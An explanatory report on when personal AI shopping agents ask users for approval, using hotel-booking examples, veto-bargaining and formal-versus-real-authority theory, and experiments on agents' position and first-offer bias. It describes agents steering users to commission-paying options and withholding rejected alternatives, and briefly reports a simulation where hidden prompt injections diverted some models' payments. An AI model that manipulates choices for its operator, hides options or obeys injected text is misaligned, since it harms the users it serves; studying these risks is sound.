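# Personal AI agents and the timing of user approval

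## What does a personal AI agent do, and when does it ask for approval?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person across websites and services. It can search, compare offers, write to sellers, fill in forms, book and pay. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one question at a time, an agent works towards a goal through many steps, and some agents keep working while the user does something else. Until recently, mainly technically skilled people used them. Colville (2026) writes in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that all the major AI companies have released agents for ordinary consumers since mid-2026. An agent's operator is the company that runs it and sets its instructions. The operator may have trained the underlying model itself or may rent one from another firm.

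An agent with access to someone's email and bank card can do harm quickly, so operators build in approval points, where the agent must stop until the user agrees. For purchases, the usual approval point is the final confirmation, just before payment, when the user sees one finished proposal and accepts or rejects it. The final confirmation comes before a commitment, which is an action that is hard or impossible to undo, such as paying, making a binding offer, cancelling a reservation or releasing personal data. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expects the user to stay involved in most agent purchases at first, with the agent sending a notification and the user approving the purchase.

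A user who can refuse at the last step has formal authority, which is the right to decide. But by the time the agent asks for confirmation, it can already have much of the real authority, which is effective control over what the decision will be. Following a single task from the start shows how this happens.

### Booking a hotel, from request to payment

Suppose a user asks for a quiet hotel in York for two people, for two nights in March, at under £180 a night. The agent first turns this request into search criteria. It cannot check prices without exact dates, so it will probably ask for them. That question is not an approval point, because the user is supplying a fact, not agreeing to anything. The £180 may or may not include breakfast. "Quiet" could mean on a side street, with few complaints about noise, or in a village four miles out, and the agent can choose one of these meanings and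 continue without asking the user.

Then the agent chooses where to look, which could be one booking platform, several, a general search engine or the hotels' own websites, normally without consulting the user. Some sellers drop out for reasons unrelated to what the user wants. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The agent's provider may also have a commercial tie, which is any payment, ownership or partnership that gives it an interest in what the user chooses. Commissions or advertising can then affect where the agent looks.

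The search consists of many small operations. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical arrangement. The agent works on a remote desktop and takes screenshots at intervals. A model that handles both images and text interprets the page, and the agent then clicks or types. On a hotel site, it enters the destination by itself. Long tasks often run to 30 steps and take 10 to 30 minutes. Several of those steps involve choices that affect later ones, such as the sort order or the number of result pages to open. If the site lists 140 hotels in York and the agent reads only the first 25 in the site's "recommended" order, it excludes 115 hotels before comparing any.

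Filtering shortens the list again. The agent drops hotels above £180, hotels with no free room and, depending on how it read "quiet", perhaps everything near the station. The options that remain are the shortlist, which marketing researchers call the consideration set. Suppose there are four. To compare them, the agent has to weigh things the user never mentioned. One hotel is £20 cheaper but gives no refunds, and another has better reviews but is a long walk from the centre. The agent may list all four with a few remarks and let the user pick, or it may choose one itself. Even when the user picks, they see only four of the 140 hotels and know them mostly through the agent's description.

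Many bookings involve no negotiation, but an agent can write to the hotel to ask for a lower rate or a late check-out. It then decides what to offer and what to reveal, for example that the couple have already bought their train tickets. This is the first stage at which the agent may well ask the user for approval, because it is sending a message to someone else. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email or message among the actions that may need additional review.

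The booking form has fields for names, a phone number and an email address. It also requires a choice of rate, bed type, cancellation terms and sometimes insurance. Submitting the personal details is itself a commitment, because the couple cannot take them back. If the site requires an account, the agent may have to hand control to the user. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, for example, pauses at a login and prompts the user to take over its browser.

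The last step is payment, when the user sees the hotel, the dates and the total, and agrees or refuses. Refusing prevents the payment but doesn't change how the agent interpreted "quiet", which sites it chose or which 115 hotels it left unread. If the user asks for another proposal, the agent may well offer the runner-up from the same shortlist.

### What the products of 2026 ask about

Zhou and colleagues tried tasks in nine agent systems and found that most ran the entire sequence on their own. Some of these paused only when they couldn't proceed because they lacked a login or payment details. Zhou and colleagues call the most common arrangement "confirmation at the end" because the user can judge the work only once it is complete. They then tested earlier checks with users.

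Such systems stopped before payment partly because the agent had no card. The newer agents from OpenAI and xAI can sign in to websites and pay. When one of them stops before a purchase, it is following a rule that its operator or user has set.

Colville names the new consumer agents as Muse, Dots, Duet, Spark, Copilot and Grok Bot. Fox News' *8 seriously annoying tasks you can hand off to an AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse is Meta's and Gemini Spark is Google's. Dots are OpenAI's, Copilot is Microsoft's and Grok Bot is xAI's, which leaves Duet as Anthropic's. OpenAI and xAI both have explicit rules for approval, which differ most over payment.

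OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions, Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. OpenAI added a means of payment on 13 November. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a wallet that requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan, Constantin writes. The payment network issues a token only after this approval. The token is a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

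At first, only US subscribers on the Pro plan could use the wallet. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended it to US subscribers on the Plus plan and began offering dots in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. The same update let dots sign in to websites through a password manager and added a view of background work where users can monitor, stop or redirect a task. The York user could step in during the search if they were watching that view at the time.

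OpenAI lets users choose when ChatGPT must ask for approval to use a connected app. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads anything from the app or changes anything in it. A looser setting lets it read without asking, and a still looser one also lets it take low-risk actions. "Allow all actions" removes the remaining prompts. OpenAI says this setting carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for a single app or account. When ChatGPT asks for approval, it shows a card describing the app and the proposed action. Sometimes it refuses an action without showing a card.

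Grok Bot leaves more to the user's settings. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, updated on 23 November 2026, describes an automated check called Auto Review that examines each action before the agent takes it. Most actions go ahead, but when one needs the user's approval, a card in the chat shows the proposed operation and its inputs, sometimes with a warning that the step is irreversible or shares data outside the chat. The user can deny the action, allow it once or choose "Always allow", which saves a rule so that similar actions run without a card in future. Users can also write up to 20 rules that permit an action and up to 20 that require the agent to ask first. A card from background work expires after 30 minutes, and the agent then does not take the action.

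Auto Review is on by default. Users can switch it off unless a team administrator requires it. When it is off, the agent acts without checking first. Once a user has saved a card, Grok Bot can fill it in at checkout without separate approval for each payment. In the app's own chats, the agent can also see the card's number and security code. xAI advises users who want to approve every payment not to save a card.

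| Product | Date | What needs confirmation | What the user sees | Can the user switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet, available through dots (OpenAI; Constantin) | Launched 13 November 2026 | Every purchase | Items, total and card, followed by a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint | No |
| Apps connected to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Undated | Depends on the setting, from every reading of data to only the riskier actions | The app and the proposed action | In part; "Allow all actions" may exist for a single app or account |
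| Grok Bot, actions in general (xAI) | Rules as of 23 November 2026 | Actions that Auto Review or the user's own rules single out | The proposed operation and its inputs, sometimes with a warning | Yes, unless a team administrator requires it |
| Grok Bot, payment with a saved card (xAI) | Rules as of 23 November 2026 | No separate approval for each payment | No separate payment card in the chat by default | Saving the card removes the step; not saving it keeps the step |

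Unlike the systems that Zhou and colleagues tried, these products can stop in the middle of a task when they reach certain kinds of action. OpenAI's examples include sending messages, editing or deleting files, changing security settings, making purchases and sharing sensitive information. xAI recommends that users set explicit limits on a similar range of actions, and adds accepting legal terms, which in the York booking would include the cancellation policy.

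Neither list includes choosing a booking site or ruling out a hotel. OpenAI's strictest setting makes the agent ask before it reads from a connected app, but doesn't tell the user which results the agent will keep. A user-written rule in Grok Bot would probably not help much either, because the rules apply to actions, such as running a command or using an app, and an agent that reads 25 listings and mentions four has taken no separate action to which a rule could apply. The user can instead write a stopping point into the request. xAI encourages this, with an example in which the agent must show the current value, the proposed value and the expected effect before it asks for approval. The York user could likewise require a list of every hotel the agent rejected and why. The user must think of this beforehand, since an approval, in xAI's words, "does not reverse work already completed".

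Some purchases may soon have no final confirmation. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users will over time hand purchases entirely to their agents and set limits on spending, categories or time periods instead. Such a recorded authorisation, called a mandate, states what an agent may buy or do, within which limits and for how long. The "Always allow" rules in Grok Bot are roughly similar. Mandates appeal partly because they relieve approval fatigue, the decline in attention that sets in when an agent asks too often. The user agrees to a mandate before the search begins, and may see the chosen hotel only after the agent has paid for it.

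### The user as approver

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, provides a vocabulary for these differences. It defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to act without the user. It treats this as a decision separate from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent can still have to consult its user before every step. The essay describes five levels, each named after the user's remaining role. It illustrates them with an agent that helps write a research report, but they also apply to the hotel booking.

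At the lowest level the user is an operator, meaning the person at the controls rather than the company that runs the agent. The York user would plan the search, open the booking sites and judge the hotels, while the agent suggested search terms or summarised reviews on request. As a collaborator, the user shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, the two divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any moment. As a consultant, the user lets the agent lead. The agent plans and carries out the task but asks for preferences and feedback along the way, and the user influences the work by commenting or asking for changes.

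The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle that it cannot clear alone. It may have failed at something, lack a password, or need a signature for a consequential action. The agent still displays its plan but does not invite comments on it. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The final confirmation makes the user an approver rather than a consultant. In the essay's example, an agent about to write up its research asks an approver to confirm the format it has already picked, a casual document in bullet points, whereas it might ask a consultant what they want from the report. In York, the agent would ask a consultant, for example, whether quiet matters more than a short walk, while the answer could still change the search. It would give an approver the name of a hotel and a price. An approver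 who rejects the proposal gets alternatives, but the agent selects those too.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* recommends the approver arrangement for tasks with many low-stakes decisions, where the agent's choices save effort and a mistake does little harm. Booking a weekend hotel seems to fit, since no single filter in the York search matters much, although together the filters determine where the couple will stay. But the paper leaves open how to keep approval from turning into rubber-stamping and how an agent can reliably recognise which actions are consequential. In discussing risk assessment, it also concludes that an agent that can earn money after a simple approval from its user carries similar risks to one that can do so by itself.

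The essay also distinguishes agency from autonomy. Agency is the capacity to act, which grows with the tools an agent has, and autonomy is the freedom to act without the user. ChatGPT Wallet increases a dot's agency by letting it pay, but the fingerprint check limits its autonomy at that one step. A saved card gives Grok Bot more of both. If Auto Review is also off, Grok Bot comes close to the observer level, though its user can still send it instructions.

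The levels describe whole agents, but a user's role can change within a single task. A dot's owner who follows the activity view and redirects the search is acting much like a consultant. An owner who puts the phone away until the notification arrives is at most an observer while the dot searches and filters, then becomes an approver when the hotel, the total and the card appear on the screen.

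## How can the main choices be made before a user who can still say no?

A user who confirms a hotel in York is choosing between that hotel and whatever they would do without it. The other 139 hotels have already been ruled out. The blogger benjosaur, who works on AI projects in government, argues in *Does the human still make the decision?* that earlier decisions limit the options left for the final one. In the post's example, AI sorts thousands of responses to a public consultation into themes before officials decide what to legislate. Different themes might have led to a different law, even though people would still have made the final decision. The post adds that a different outcome doesn't by itself prove a loss of control, since two civil servants would also sort the responses differently. Its argument is therefore about the spread of outcomes over many cases.

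Economists worked out how weak a veto can be long before AI agents existed, first for local budgets and later for companies.

### One proposal, take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums in which officials propose a budget, such as a school budget, and residents accept or reject it. If residents reject it, a fallback budget takes effect, usually one set by law. Only the officials can make a proposal, so Romer and Rosenthal call them the agenda setter.

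The model makes strict assumptions. The setter wants to spend as much as possible and knows exactly what each voter wants. There is one vote, everyone takes part, and the setter cannot change the fallback. Each voter has an ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are above or below it. The setter therefore looks for the largest budget that a majority finds at least as good as the fallback.

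A single voter whose ideal budget is 100, and who minds a shortfall as much as an excess, accepts any proposal that is no further from 100 than the fallback. If the fallback is 80, the setter can get 120. If it is 40, the setter can get 160, and if it is zero, 200. The main result is that the worse the fallback, the more the setter gains from being the only one who can propose. A setter facing a fallback at or above the middle voter's ideal gains nothing, because no larger budget would pass.

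Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will approve for a new one, and if the old one is bad enough, a majority approves a sum that every voter would prefer to be smaller. They also derive the "seemingly perverse" result that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, because the fallback is then a modest budget instead of none.

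An agent that presents one finished proposal puts its user in the voter's position. The operator, acting through the agent, is the setter, and the fallback is whatever the user would do after refusing, such as searching alone or staying at home. Some of the model's assumptions fit agents better than others. An agent that can read someone's email and past bookings may know more about what that person wants than a school board knows about its voters, though it will still often have to guess. Unlike the setter in the model, it can also affect the fallback, for example by sending a proposal the evening before the trip, when the user has little time to look elsewhere.

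Users can also ask for another proposal. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) extends the model to a proposer who is unsure what the other side wants and can try again. Each refusal gives the proposer information, so the next offer may be better. That makes refusing more useful than in a single vote, though the agent still picks the alternatives.

### Three hotels

Suppose a user asks an agent for a hotel in Ghent, and three hotels have rooms. Hotel A is worth 60 euros more to the user than its price, hotel B 45 and hotel C 10. The hotels pay commissions of 2, 12 and 30 euros respectively to the agent's operator. The agent describes C accurately and shows nothing else. If the user refuses, they must search alone. They expect to find a hotel worth 20 euros more than its price, but they value the time spent searching at 15 euros, so refusing is worth only 5 euros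 to them. The user therefore approves C, although A would have been worth 50 euros more.

The user has already read the screen carefully and made the right decision on the information available, so better prospects elsewhere would have helped them, but closer attention to the proposal would not. Suppose the user knows Ghent and expects to find a hotel worth 50, or 35 after the cost of searching. They now refuse C, and the operator does best by proposing B, which earns it 12 euros instead of the 2 it would get from A. The user accepts because B is worth 45 to them, but they still get 15 less than they would from A. The operator would propose A only if the user expected a net gain of more than 45 from searching.

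| What the agent shows | Net value of the user's own search | What the user does | User's gain | Operator's commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 5 | Approves C | 10 | 30 |
| C only | 35 | Refuses and searches | 35 (expected) | 0 |
| B only | 35 | Approves B | 45 | 12 |
| A, B and C, truthfully | 5 or 35 | Picks A | 60 | 2 |

Because the user has a veto, they never accept less than they expect from their own search, but the operator decides how much more they get. In the first case, the operator made an extra 28 euros from C, which cost the user 50 euros.

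An operator may not know which kind of user it has. Proposing B earns it 12 euros from every user, while proposing C earns 30 from users with poor prospects and nothing from the rest. C is therefore the more profitable proposal if more than 40% of users have poor prospects, even if most users refuse it. This calculation leaves out subscribers who might cancel after a few such proposals, and the risk of losing them is a real restraint on an operator that depends on subscriptions.

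Showing more hotels helps only if good ones are among them. If the agent lists hotel D, worth 4 euros, alongside C, the user still picks C. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) examines when a self-interested proposer would offer a real choice, and mentions a salesperson facing a customer as one case. The proposer does not know which offers the other side would veto. If the risk of a veto is great enough, the proposer does best to offer a full menu, and the person with the veto often gets their first choice. If the risk is small, the proposer may offer only its own favourite. A hotel website that cannot tell whether a visitor cares about quiet or parking therefore has a reason to list both quiet hotels and hotels with parking. A self-interested operator has less reason to do so if its agent knows the user well.

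### Approving without checking

The user in Ghent knew what C was worth, but often a user doesn't know even that. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why such a user may sensibly approve anyway. In its model, a principal has the formal authority to choose a project, and a subordinate investigates the possibilities and recommends one. Here the user is the principal and the AI agent is the subordinate.

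At first, all the projects look alike to both of them. The principal can also investigate, with effort. She has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Some projects are bad enough that neither would choose without information. If the principal's favourite project is worth B to her, the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. In the basic model the subordinate works for a fixed wage, so the principal cannot pay for better recommendations.

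A principal who has learned the facts picks the project she likes best. If she hasn't, she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because the recommended project benefits her on average, whereas doing nothing gains her nothing and choosing at random could turn out badly. The subordinate then has the real authority, even though the principal could have refused. Her expected gain is E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B, minus the effort she spends investigating. E and e are the probabilities that she and the subordinate learn the facts, B is her gain from her favourite project, and α is the share of B that the subordinate's recommendation gives her on average.

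Suppose the best hotel is worth 60 euros and the agent always has a proposal, so that e is 1. If α is 0.5, a user with a 10% chance of learning the facts can expect 33 euros, and raising that chance to 60% increases the expected gain to 48, so the extra checking is worth 15 euros. If α is 0.9, the same effort raises the expected gain only from 54.60 to 57.60, or by 3 euros. A user with a well-matched agent therefore has little reason to check and can sensibly approve quickly. But Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that the principal knows α, which a user generally doesn't. A user who believes α is 0.9 when it is 0.5 skips checks worth 15 euros, thinking they are worth 3.

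In the model, the subordinate also gains real authority when the principal supervises many people and has less attention for each, or must decide quickly and has less time to investigate. Both conditions apply to a user who has several agent tasks running and gets a notification about the last room at a given price. People may also have less defensible reasons for approving without looking, but the model doesn't depend on them.

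The subordinate can make checking easier by sharing what he knows. A list of rejected hotels with reasons would be such information. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, if the two sides' interests are far enough apart, he does better to withhold it, because a well-informed principal might overrule him. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) reaches a similar result for take-it-or-leave-it offers. If the other side would accept the proposer's favourite option given what it already believes, the proposer should offer that option and explain nothing.

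A veto still has some force in Aghion and Tirole's model if the recommendation might be worse than doing nothing, because the principal can withhold approval until the subordinate proves that it isn't. A user could likewise insist on seeing the hotel's own cancellation terms before agreeing. That can rule out a disastrous booking, but the user would still be offered C instead of A.

Later work extends the distinction to AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses it to suggest that an AI system's incentive to share information depends on what it believes the human already knows. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies it to managers who rely on AI advice. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. For research done jointly by people and AI, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026)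 treats approval as substantive only if the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate a recommendation. A confirmation card with a hotel, a total and two buttons lets the user override the agent's choice but does little to meet the other conditions.

Aghion and Tirole argue that losing control also has a benefit, because a principal who interferes less gets more initiative from her subordinate. She may therefore do well to take on more subordinates than she can supervise closely. This part of the theory fits AI agents less well, since software does not become discouraged when overruled. Users usually leave an agent alone to save time.

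### How much of a choice lies in the shortlist

These models show what can happen, but they don't measure how much of an ordinary purchase depends on the shortlist. Marketing research offers a rough estimate. People who face many brands usually screen them quickly, then choose from the few that remain. *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) collects figures on the size of these shortlists. Shoppers seriously considered a median of four shampoos when more than 30 were on sale. For cars, the median was about eight in an American study and two in a Norwegian one.

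They also report an estimate of how much this screening matters, from Hauser's *Testing the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Significance of Probabilistic Choice Models* (1978). Hauser used entropy, information theory's measure of uncertainty, to calculate how much each kind of information helps predict what people choose. Knowing which products people considered accounted for 78% of the explainable uncertainty, and their measured preferences among those products accounted for the other 22%. *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009) rounds the first figure to 80% and omits the word "explainable". The earlier wording is safer because some of the variation in people's choices may be impossible for any model to explain.

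The 78% comes from a single analysis almost fifty years old, of people who had done their own screening. It measures how well a shortlist predicts a purchase, not how much a buyer loses through a poor shortlist. That loss can be small, since Hauser and colleagues point out that the best of five or six reasonably chosen cars is nearly as good as the best of 350 and takes far less effort to find. If the agent in Ghent had shown B and C, the user would have chosen B and lost only 15 euros. This depends on the shortlist being reasonable, and people who make their own at least earn no commission from it.

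Users' own screening is often crude, however, and an agent could easily do better. When researchers at MIT asked people to sort descriptions of cars into those they would and wouldn't consider, 87% took less than eight seconds per car, and 76% used a simple rule. In 2008, Buick tied with Lexus for first place in a dependability study, yet Hauser and colleagues report that almost two-thirds of Californian consumers rejected cars from its maker, General Motors, without evaluating them.

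In Hauser and Wernerfelt's model, a person considers another brand only if the expected improvement in the best option outweighs the effort of thinking about one more. Software makes that effort very small. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) notes that agents can systematically scan a broader range of products than people can, though it also tests whether page position and sponsorship affect what they pick. An agent that read all 140 listings in York would probably give its user a better shortlist than an evening of tired browsing would. But the user would still be delegating the stage that, on Hauser's estimate, accounts for most of what is predictable about the choice.

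### When refusing works

A user who stays in York every spring may see immediately that the proposed hotel is poor value and know of a better one two streets away. This user is Aghion and Tirole's informed principal, who needs the agent mainly to make the booking. To be informed in this sense, the user must also know about the hotels that the agent left out. Someone who can judge only the hotel on the screen is in the same position as the user in Ghent.

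Making refusal less costly helps even a user who knows little. If searching alone cost 2 euros instead of 15, the first user in Ghent could expect a net gain of 18 euros and would refuse C, so the operator would have to propose B. A refundable room that the user already holds has the same effect, because a user with a decent fallback can refuse a bad proposal. If that room were worth 50 euros to the user, the operator would have to offer A. The modest budget that Romer and Rosenthal's officials could set without a vote was a similar fallback.

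Competition between agents undermines the assumption that only one party can propose. Suppose the user puts the same request to two agents from different operators. If one proposes C, the other can win the booking with B, and the first can win it back only with A. Both operators would rather earn 2 euros than nothing, so the user is likely to end up with A. But the user has to ask twice and perhaps give two companies access to the same personal data. Both agents must also be able to reach the same sellers, and companies such as Amazon already keep agents out. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition among setters would remove their power or only reduce it.

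Loyalty is the simplest remedy. An operator that earned the same from every hotel would have no financial reason to hide A, and its users could approve quickly at little risk. Good intentions protect users less than having no stake in the choice does. Romer and Rosenthal's setter may be a school superintendent who sincerely believes the community needs a larger school budget, but voters still get the same inflated proposal.

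It is fair to object that people have always relied on others to narrow their choices. Shop assistants bring out three pairs of shoes, search engines rank millions of pages, and travel agents recommend the hotels they know, often for a commission. Most customers manage well enough, and the theory of vetoes was never specific to AI. Customers have also had ways to keep these intermediaries in check. In a shoe shop, they can see the shelves, know whom the assistant works for and can walk to the shop next door. Search engine users can scroll down, change the query and open the pages, so they do much of the comparing themselves.

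The travel agent is the closest match, because the customer may hear about only a few hotels and judge them by the agent's account. But a travel agent handles only travel, while a personal AI agent may also choose the insurance, the restaurant and the birthday present, using what it has learned from the user's messages, and may do most of the searching while the user is elsewhere. The difference is one of degree, and it can favour the AI agent. A loyal one that reads every listing would serve its user better than a travel agent with five favourite hotels and a commission on each. We know from the old intermediaries that people can live with a weak veto when other checks support it, but not that a veto is enough without those checks.

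### Error, misread preferences and divided loyalty

Even a loyal agent may propose hotel C. Perhaps A's page failed to load, or the agent took "quiet" to mean outside the city, or the operator wanted the 30 euros. The user sees the same hotel, dates and total in each case, but different information would have revealed each failing.

An error is a mistake about facts or in carrying out the task. A final confirmation is quite good at exposing errors in what it displays, such as the wrong date or a third guest. But if the agent wrongly reports free cancellation, the user would have to open the hotel's page to find out. And if A is missing because its page didn't load, nothing on the confirmation screen is false, and only a record of the search would show that A was left out.

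Even without a conflict of interest, an agent can get every fact right and still misread what the user wants. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) models a shopping assistant whose only aim is to help the customer. The assistant must infer what the customer likes from limited exchanges, because explaining preferences precisely takes effort, which customers weigh against the benefit of better-targeted recommendations. The York user typed "quiet" because a full account of their feelings about traffic, bars and thin walls didn't seem worth the time.

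Some preferences don't exist yet when the user makes the request. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) distinguishes preferences that people can state in advance from those they form by seeing options, reflecting or trying things out. It assigns reordering the usual printer paper, an example of the first kind, entirely to the agent, and leaves a honeymoon in Japan to the couple, with the agent assisting. A weekend in York falls somewhere between. The user may discover that a river view matters to them only when they see a hotel with one beside a hotel without one. A confirmation screen with one hotel gives them nothing to compare, so they may happily approve it and never learn that they would have preferred another. A question or a varied shortlist earlier in the search could have brought the preference out.

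An agent with divided loyalty may have understood the request and found A, but its operator gains if the user takes C. More questions about the user's wishes won't help here, and may even tell the operator how poor a proposal the user would accept. The user needs to know about the commission or to see a comparison from someone who doesn't receive it. Asking users whether they noticed anything wrong is of limited help. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book with the help of an AI shopping assistant, which in some versions had instructions to persuade them. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which of the books recommended in that session. Participants could therefore pick out a book that the assistant had pushed, but not one that it had never mentioned.

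## What sways an agent's search and comparison?

When an agent proposes a hotel, its user can't tell whether the agent chose it for its price and reviews or because it was near the top of the page. Researchers couldn't tell from a single booking either, so they usually build a mock shop, have an agent make thousands of purchases in it, and change the page at random each time. If a product sells more often in the top row than in the bottom row, and nothing else differs on average, the row must be the cause.

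### Thousands of purchases in a mock shop

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* used this method in 2025 to test Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model made almost 4,000 choices from pages that showed eight products in two rows. The researchers shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "sponsored" or "overall pick" (the shop's own recommendation).

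They then estimated each feature's influence with a logit model, a standard equation for studying choices. Each feature gets a coefficient, β, and adding the feature multiplies a product's odds of selection by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient of "overall pick" was 1.06, so the label multiplied the odds by about 2.9 (e^1.06). If the agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the label raises that to about 24% (odds of 2.9 to 9).

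| Change to a product with a 10% chance of selection | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "overall pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position also had a large effect. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it chose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the left-hand column, while the other two models tended to choose from it less often, so no position was best with all three. The researchers also estimated the effect of price, which let them express these effects in money. A seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without losing sales with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but could raise it by only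 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

All three agents otherwise shopped sensibly, preferring cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products. A 1% price rise reduced a product's chances of being chosen by about 1.6% to 2.2%, similar to its effect on human shoppers. The agents were also slightly less likely to choose products labeled as sponsored. But buying an advertisement usually gets a product a better position, which can easily help it more than the label hurts it.

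Agents still favoured options in high positions when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list or told the agents to ignore position. Telling them to ignore position and prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "overall pick" label, though some position bias remained. Users can therefore influence what an agent weighs by stating a preference, but they can't easily stop it from favouring certain places on the page by telling it to.

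The wording of product descriptions had a less consistent effect. A second AI system rewrote one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. The new description made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the tests. In the rest, the effect was sometimes large, and one phone cover gained 23.6 percentage points of market share with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

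Changing the price in such experiments may also change what a model infers about features the page doesn't mention. For instance, an agent may take a more expensive hotel to be quieter. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites evidence of this problem from simulations of consumers. Its own method sets a persuasive cue against a price difference in the same choice and looks for the price gap at which they balance. The problem is more serious for explaining why an agent chose a product than for predicting what it will buy.

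### When businesses reply

A mock shop shows all its products at once, whereas an agent that writes to hotels receives offers one by one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) studied the second situation by simulating a market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, wrote to the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. If a purchase met every requirement, the customer gained twice the items' average price, minus the price paid. Otherwise, the customer lost the price paid.

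In one test, three identical businesses differed only in their place in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, so they had little of the position bias that similar models showed in the mock shop. But the small model Qwen3-4B chose the restaurant listed third 57% of the time.

Every model favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted it in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, which compared most, took the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If booking agents behave the same way, a hotel that answers in a second will often beat a better one that takes a minute, and the user will see only the agent's choice at the final confirmation.

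Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. When the number of results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that contacting more unsuitable businesses made the agent more likely to receive a poor proposal early and accept it. An agent that reads all 140 hotels in York may therefore not produce a better shortlist than one that reads 25. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches from the start, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

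Some businesses in the simulation cheated by claiming false awards, inventing customer reviews, or hiding text in their descriptions that looked like instructions to the agent, a trick called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller models were more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the cheating business.

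### Newer models

A listing's position on the page appears to have less influence on agents that reason for longer. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared human shopping records with 7,000 sessions by five language models. The agents inspected more listings than people do. Like people, they were less likely to open a listing further down the page, but the effect was smaller, and listings in the middle fared worst. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort, meaning they did little computation before answering. More effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that showed one. Extra reasoning costs money, so the operator's budget may partly determine how much a hotel's position on the page affects the user's shortlist.

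The largest of these comparisons, *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), gave 28 models from eight companies the same 3,600 choices between real hotels in New York, and presented each choice in two orders. Five small models picked the hotel listed first between 88% and 100% of the time, whatever its price or quality. The other 23 responded to what the hotels offered, although at least one of them still picked the first about 81% of the time. Kireyev found that more capable models chose more consistently but did not agree with one another on which hotels to choose.

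One task offered a three-star hotel at $148 a night with a guest rating of 8.0, and a four-star hotel at $281 with a rating of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper hotel, while Phi-4 Mini chose the more expensive one. Across all the two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even among the models that chose most consistently, average prices ranged from $247 to $346.

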